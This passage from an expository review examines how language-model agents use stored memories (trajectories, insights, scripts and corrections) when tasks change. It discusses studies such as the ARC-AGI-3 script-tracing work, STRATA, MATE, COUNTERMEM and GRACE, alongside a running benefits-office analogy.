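The two papers' findings are also closer than their titles suggest. In both, memory of any kind improved the average, and so did general guidance. Wang and colleagues' best design writes such guidance for most tasks, and it beat plain trajectories in all nine combinations. When to generalise and whether to keep the result remain in dispute. When Kim and colleagues had a model rewrite retrieved insights to suit each task, the agent solved 181 of 290 tasks, compared with 187 using unchanged insights. The difference is small, but rewriting an insight can't restore details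 it left out, whereas a program that starts from trajectories still has them.

A better test would combine the two experiments by starting Wang and colleagues' design with trajectories from an unrelated kind of task, then letting it practise for several rounds. If it still did better than stored insights, there would be little reason to store insights. If it did worse, an agent would need some lessons that apply beyond the tasks they came from. Until then, keeping the trajectories is safer, because a program can always derive new insights from them but can't reverse the process.

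### Exemplars and principles in an agent's memory

Schön thought that a professional could use one episode to handle later ones without first drawing a general principle from it. Anti-Persistence is close to this view, because it keeps whole episodes and doesn't generalise from them until the next task arrives. But its agents then usually put a general lesson into words before acting, and those that received only the old trajectories did less well.

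Kim and colleagues' insights are principles without the examples they came from. Most of them resemble Quist's advice to Petra to work back and forth between the single unit and the whole building. Such advice is about how to work more than what to build, which may be why it is useful for very different tasks. The general statements carried over to other kinds of task at least as well as the detailed records did, which is evidence against the strong form of Schön's claim.

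Kuhn's point that a student can know F = ma and still pick out the wrong forces applies to these agents too. One insight was to check that the necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. An agent that had to train a program to find its way through mazes took this as a reason to do only a short training run, and failed. The advice was sound, but the agent misjudged what following it would involve. The original trajectory might have prevented the mistake by showing what the check looked like.

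Wang and colleagues' agents did worse with lessons and trajectories than with trajectories alone, even though storing both seems natural and CHEF did so when it kept a repaired recipe together with a warning about the failure. The difference may lie in where the principles came from. CHEF derived its warnings from a simulation whose rules Hammond had written, and the rule for addition that Hu and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 was correct. Wang and colleagues' agents had to infer their own lessons from a few attempts, some of them already influenced by earlier lessons.

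## What happens when agents' tasks change

Memento's held-out questions came from new sources, but the same kinds of search plan still worked. Five preprints from 2026 change the tasks in more definite ways: a game's controls reverse, a goal becomes its opposite, an agent's commands change, a request differs in one condition, or the mix of customers shifts and then shifts back. No independent group has yet replicated any of the five.

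### Coding agents in games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, has seven numbered actions and a reset, and must find out what the actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels. The actions keep their names throughout, but the layout, objects and winning condition change, often so much that a rule learned on one level fails on the next.

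In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) followed what agents learned from one level to the next. The agents used language models with fixed weights and kept what they learned in files, as Python scripts and plain-text notes. A separate program logged every action and the resulting grid. The agents received only the log's location, not the grid itself, so they had to write scripts to find out anything about the game. Their rules and plans therefore ended up in files that the researchers could read.

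The researchers noted which level was open when an agent wrote each script, then checked what happened to the script once the agent had cleared that level. There were four possibilities:

- **Reference:** a later script runs or imports the old one.
- **Copying:** a different later script contains one of the old script's functions, unchanged.
- **Rewriting:** the agent writes a new version of the script.
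- **Abandonment:** the agent does none of these.

In seven runs on the 25 public games, agents using three language models crossed 689 boundaries between levels. Scripts referred to other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of these references crossed a boundary. Agents later rewrote 523 of the 2,319 scripts they had written before a boundary, reused another 70 and abandoned the remaining 1,726 (74%).

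Most scripts were too specific to their level to be useful on the next one. One simulator, for example, fixed the board at 19 by 19 when it loaded, but the next level had a different board. When agents rewrote a script, they typically kept the general rules and replaced the details. In one game, the agent kept five functions that described how the game works and replaced four others that covered the player's disc, the pieces on the board, the units that chase the player, and the winning condition.

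The 74% is a share of files, so it doesn't measure how much knowledge the agents lost. An agent could reread an abandoned script and use its idea in new code. It also still had the complete log, so it could work out a forgotten rule again. The Anti-Persistence design described earlier also keeps the record of what happened and derives its guidance again from that record.

The agents never removed anything from their notes. In one game, an agent described the player with a two-cell model, "corrected" this to a one-cell model, and returned to two cells 80 actions later. The rejected descriptions stayed in the file, so the agent had to consult the log to settle the contradiction. An earlier agent that Wu and colleagues built kept its memory entirely in prose. It inferred from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, listed this under confirmed mechanics, and relied on it from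 then on. If the rule had been a script, the agent could have checked it by running it against the log.

### A control that reverses

An agent can use the log to find a rule that was never true, but not a rule that held on the last level and fails on the next. In the game m0r0, two markers have mirrored horizontal controls. The action that brings them together on level 4 reverses direction on level 5 and again on level 6. This is the same kind of novelty as the benefits office's new statute, because the same input now has a different right answer.

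All three runs with Anthropic's Opus 5 carried the old direction into level 5, where it was wrong. One run had stored the direction as a fixed value in its script. It edited the value after the failure and carried the new one into level 6, where that value was also wrong. The other two runs replaced the value with a parameter that the agent has to supply each time it uses the script. On level 6, both tried the two possible directions and found the right one within a few actions.

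The parameter worked because it separated what stayed the same from what changed. The agent kept the general method for bringing the markers together but had to choose a direction each time it ran the script. The benefits office could do something similar by changing "illness excuses a late application" in its guidance to "illness excuses a delay of up to ___ days", with the number filled in from current law. An official would then have to look up the law each time and would find the new statute.

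This repair came too late for level 5, because nothing on level 4 indicated that the direction could change. It also relied on an easy test, since there were only two directions and the game immediately showed which was right. An agent can also undo this kind of repair. In one run of another game, Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker model, used a parameter for step size on level 2 but replaced it with fixed numbers on level 3.

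The evidence for the parameter comes from three runs of one game. The run in which the mistake happened twice had the highest overall score of all seven, so the mistake can't have lowered it much. Wu and colleagues varied the models, prompts and settings between runs, so the runs aren't repetitions of one experiment.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

The official score compares how many actions a player needs with how many a fairly good first-time human player needs. It depends heavily on which games the agent plays and on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game and determines what information the model can keep.

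ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also has semi-private games that it doesn't publish. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test was released. Its page *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another by September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

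| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, three runs | public | Wu and colleagues' files and log | 6.78% to 8.39% |
| Opus 4.7 | public | the same | 46.82% |
| Opus 5, three runs | public | the same | 96.87% to 99.95% |
| Opus 5 | semi-private | ARC Prize Foundation's test | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Standard, the same for all companies' models | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's input | 99.9% |

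The two sets of scores for Opus 5 come from different games and different harnesses, so they don't show how much either change contributed. For GPT-6 Astra, changing only the harness changed the score by 37 points. ARC Prize Foundation treats the Standard score as the one to compare with other models.

Keeping information from earlier in a game therefore seems to matter a great deal, but a high score doesn't mean that an agent succeeded by recalling earlier solutions. In the run that scored 99.95%, the agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a boundary. A capable model with a complete log may work out each level afresh. The scoring encourages this because only moves in the game count, so an agent can reread the log and run scripts without affecting its score.

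*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends measuring what memory contributes by comparing an agent that has its accumulated memory with the same agent after a reset. Wu and colleagues had no baseline without memory. Their agents also couldn't see the files from other games, so the study covers transfer only between levels of the same game.

### A procedure for the opposite goal

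In m0r0, the controls changed and the goal stayed the same, but a goal can also change while the task still looks familiar. "Heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies" involve the same object and similar wording, so their embeddings are close together, but the procedure for one is exactly wrong for the other. The request states the goal, so no feature is missing as it was with F's flood, but a general measure of similarity gives too little weight to the words that distinguish the two goals.

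Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STRATA*, report a failure in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple experiments. On tasks that involved finding something living, Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory, scored −100 with one version of DeepSeek-V4 and −80 with another. An agent without memory solved these tasks. The researchers say Hermes failed because it retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it step by step. But the agent without memory was a different, simpler agent, so other parts of Hermes could explain some of the difference.

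STRATA, their own system, labels each stored procedure with its operation and its object. It scores a procedure's relevance to a new task as follows:

score = 0.40 × similarity of content + 0.25 × similarity of purpose + 0.30 × share of labels in common + 0.05 × overlap in words

The melting and cooling tasks have three labels between them (heat, cool and tin) and share only tin, so their label similarity is 1/3. Suppose the other three similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The score is then 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025, or about 0.69. If both tasks involved heating tin, it would be about 0.89. The different labels lower the score, but STRATA retrieves anything above 0.35, so it could still retrieve the wrong procedure.

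STRATA therefore adds contrast links between stored procedures with opposite operations. When it retrieves one of them, it also retrieves the other, with a warning not to confuse the two. These are the results with the stronger version of DeepSeek-V4:

| Version | ScienceWorld (23 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 household tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks on websites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80.6 | 84.0 | 34.4 |
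| STRATA without contrast links | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| STRATA with links placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| STRATA with links placed by a rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

The links helped most where opposite operations are common, which supports the explanation. Such operations are rare on websites, where the links added less than two points. However, the largest gain comes from only 23 tasks. One task going from −100 to 100 raises their average by 200/23, or 8.7 points, so two such tasks could account for almost all of the 18-point gain. Zhu and colleagues averaged three runs in different task orders, but still don't claim that STRATA beats the best other memory systems on ScienceWorld.

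The rule also depends on a list of opposites that people supplied, which contained only two pairs, heat and cool, and create and delete. Neither pair obviously applies to finding something living, so the experiment doesn't show that contrast links would have prevented the failure that motivated them. In three tasks designed as traps, STRATA retrieved both the warning and the right procedure every time, but the agent's success depended on whether the model followed the warning.

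Comparing operations and objects, the simpler remedy, contributed more overall. Removing the labels from the score lowered the average across the benchmarks by 13.1 points, compared with 6.5 for removing the contrast links.

### Old commands in familiar tasks

A stored case can also have the right goal and a sound plan but use commands that no longer work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, using 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. Embodied agents act in a physical or simulated world. The agents in this study could retrieve ten of 252 successful trajectories, but some of these trajectories used commands from an older version of the program. The right answer changes only in a very limited way here, because the same plan still works once someone translates its commands.

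| What the agent received | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved memory | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full trajectories | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Full trajectories with updated commands | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Shortened records with updated commands | 81.3% | 93.3% |

With the old trajectories, the smaller model solved 27 tasks instead of 97. Full trajectories also hurt a non-Qwen model, reducing GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 78.4% to 59.7%. These agents evidently followed their records closely, as Xiong and colleagues had found with other agents.

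The remedy, called MATE, edits each trajectory after retrieval by removing outdated instructions, extracting each action with the observations before and after it, replacing old commands using fixed rules, and shortening the result. With these records, the smaller model solved 109 tasks and the larger one solved 125, which were 12 and 8 more than they solved without memory. Only the larger model's gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

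Most of the recovery came from updating the commands. The old cases had a sound structure, but a small surface difference in their commands ruined them. Changing 19 of 877 lines raised the smaller model from 20.1% to 82.1%. Cutting the old trajectories to about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) without updating the commands raised it only to 23.1%, so length was not the main problem. A list of updated actions without observations also did about as well as MATE.

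Rewriting was unnecessary when the stored trajectories already used current commands. In a test with such trajectories, the smaller model solved 79.9% of the household tasks with full trajectories and 76.9% with MATE's records. Full trajectories also did better on TravelPlanner, where an agent has to plan a trip that meets a budget and several other requirements. They raised the larger model's success rate from 0.3% to as much as 11.3%, while MATE reached 6.4%. MATE's shorter records may leave out connections between distant steps.

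The Qwen results come from single runs with one random seed. The rewriting rules were written for a known change of commands, and MATE rewrites only the commands that the rules cover. An agent facing an unannounced change would have no such rules.

### Corrections that no longer apply

*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) attaches a condition to each stored correction so that an agent can check whether the correction fits before using it. An agent would need a correction if, for example, it were asked to find everyone aged at least 18 in a database but searched for ages above 18, which leaves out people who are exactly 18.

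1. After the failure, COUNTERMEM proposes up to four small edits to the search.
2. It tries each edit from a copy of the original situation.
3. If an edit works better, it stores the old and new versions, the evidence, and a condition for using the correction. Here the condition is that the request includes the boundary value.
4. On a later task, it retrieves up to three similar corrections whose conditions seem to hold.
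5. A small neural network chooses one of them or decides to use none.

The second step adds the result of the action not taken, which the benefits office's table lacks. COUNTERMEM can find this result because it can copy a database and run the search again, whereas an office can't go back and try the other decision on the same applicant.

The researchers tested the stored corrections under four conditions, each with 60 pairs of old and new tasks. In the first three, the new task was a different request in the same environment, a request in a new environment, or a request that could lead to the same error in a different form. The fourth used look-alikes, which resembled the old task but for which the old correction was wrong, such as a request for people strictly above 18.

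COUNTERMEM succeeded on 67.4% of new requests in the same environment and 52.6% in a new one. It succeeded on 49.8% of look-alikes, compared with 36.4% for ReasoningBank's stored insights, a difference of about eight tasks in 60. When COUNTERMEM used a correction on a look-alike, the correction did harm 11.8% of the time. Removing the conditions raised this rate to 34.2%. On ordinary tasks, removing them raised the rate only from 4.2% to 6.1%.

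These figures are good evidence that agents can use written conditions to avoid tempting mistakes. But the test suits the method particularly well. A language model generated the look-alikes to make the stored condition false, and the researchers kept only those that passed a check confirming it was. The relevant difference was therefore always one the record already mentioned. A look-alike that differed in some unrecorded way would be harder to catch.

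Pu and colleagues ran 600 tasks from five fields with and without memory. Agents solved 94 more tasks overall with COUNTERMEM's memory than with none, and 13 more with ReasoningBank's. In formal verification, where an agent has to write programs or proofs that a checker accepts, COUNTERMEM's memory led to success on 17 tasks that had failed without it, but also to failure on 11 that had been solved.

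Another experiment gave agents corrections that were valid but belonged to other decisions. Compared with no retrieval, these mismatched corrections lowered average scores by about a point, and randomly chosen corrections raised them by less than a point. Matched corrections raised them by 18.5 points for one kind of agent and 8.2 for another. So the benefit came from the content of suitable corrections, not just from showing the model a good answer. Zhou and colleagues' tests of Memento had left that question open.

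### A mix of tasks that shifts and returns

In Hsu and Lu's *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026), the types of task stay the same but their proportions change. An agent handles simulated support requests for a telephone company, and a program updates the agent's written instructions after each of ten batches of 42 requests. Some batches contain 30 requests about picture messages and nine about mobile data, and others have the reverse. This is a covariate shift because the right way to handle each request doesn't change.

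The agent reads all its instructions at every step, so it can't avoid a bad lesson by not retrieving it. Lessons about mobile data could also conflict with earlier lessons about picture messages or make them easy to overlook. The researchers' system, GRACE, divides the instructions into separate statements and links those that support each other, refine each other or describe consecutive steps. After each update, it checks the statements linked to the changed ones for contradictions and repetition. This is the "scoped verification" in the paper's title. For example, a general rule about restarting a phone might have an exception for customers abroad. If the rule changed, GRACE would check the exception too because the two are linked.

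The researchers tested each version on 66 separate requests, three times each, and counted a request as solved only if the agent succeeded all three times. With its original instructions, it solved 9.1%. These are the averages over five independent runs:

| How the program updates the instructions | After 6 batches | After 8 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ordinary text | 21.5% | 23.6% | 19.1% |
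| Linked statements, without the check | 45.8% | 30.3% | 24.8% |
| Linked statements, with the check | 53.0% | 59.4% | 66.1% |

Every method was better on average than leaving the instructions alone, so the later losses reduced earlier gains and were not negative transfer. Without the check, linked statements helped early but later lost much of their advantage. The check took about six language model calls per update, compared with one for ordinary text. Hsu and Lu didn't test a text-based method with the same number of calls, so they can't say how much of the gain comes from the extra computation.

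The test of shifting and returning is much weaker evidence than the table because its figures come from a single run of each method, and the five replications didn't include the measurements needed to repeat them. The test measures performance on a type of request after a round with one mix, then again after the mix has changed for a round and returned. GRACE's success rate for mobile data dropped by 23.3 percentage points in the first cycle and later recovered, but its rate for ordinary text dropped by 50 points and never recovered.

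GRACE can find contradictions by comparing lessons with one another. This comparison can't show that a consistent set of instructions is out of date, such as the benefits office's instructions after a new statute. To detect that, the agent would first have to fail, and the program would then have to identify the cause.

### Comparing the remedies

The gains below come from different tasks and models, so their sizes don't rank the remedies.

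| Remedy | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking conditions | a written condition that the agent can check | Pu and colleagues: harmful use on look-alikes was 11.8% with conditions and 34.2% without |
| Rewriting the case | rules for converting old forms into new ones | Li and colleagues: the smaller model's success rate with MATE was 81.3% with updated commands and 51.5% without |
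| Marking contrasts | a list of opposites | Zhu and colleagues: the ScienceWorld score was 96.7 with links and 78.7 without |
| Testing in the environment | a cheap test with a clear result | Wu and colleagues: two runs found the reversed direction within a few actions |
| Declining to retrieve | a way to recognise unhelpful cases | no separate measurement in these studies |

Checking conditions is the most promising of these for application F. The benefits office could store the refusal in case 4 with the condition that nothing had prevented the applicant from posting the form on time. A program that read F's letter could then detect that the flood violates this condition. Someone must have thought about why the refusal was justified, but they need not have foreseen floods. The flood would not violate a narrower condition, such as that the applicant wasn't ill.

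Rewriting old cases suits a change that people already understand. If the new statute limits the illness excuse to seven days, the office can change its old grants with longer delays into refusals. The rewritten files would be useful precedents under the new law, but the office would have to remove their recorded results, because nobody has observed how those refusals would turn out.

Contrast links have an even narrower use, because they help only when an agent confuses two known procedures and the link existed before the mistake. For example, an office could link its files on applying for a benefit with those on cancelling one. Contrast links wouldn't help with F or the new statute, because neither involves a pair of opposite goals.

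Testing can reveal a change that nobody anticipated. The agents in m0r0 could detect that the controls had reversed by trying an action and watching the markers, without knowing why they had reversed. COUNTERMEM tests a correction on the old task before storing it, which shows that the correction worked there but not that it will work on the next task. The full system, which both tests and stores corrections, raised scores by 18.5 and 8.2 points for the two kinds of agent. Storing untested corrections raised them by only 5.2 and 2.1 points, and testing alternatives without storing them by 7.1 and 3.4.

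The benefits office can rarely run such a test. It may take months to learn how a decision turned out, and an applicant who was wrongly refused goes without the benefit in the meantime. The official could sometimes take a smaller, reversible step, such as paying part of the benefit while checking the applicant's story.

Retrieving nothing at least limits the harm from old trajectories. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an agent with the smaller model would have solved 70 more tasks by ignoring the old trajectories than by using them unchanged, but it would have missed the 12 further tasks that MATE's records helped it solve. STRATA retrieves nothing when every stored item scores below its threshold, and COUNTERMEM's network can choose to make no correction, but neither study measures how much this option contributes.

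A similarity threshold would also have missed most of the harmful cases in these experiments. The procedures for opposite goals, the trajectories with old commands and the corrections for look-alikes were all close to the new task by ordinary measures, just as F was close to case 4.
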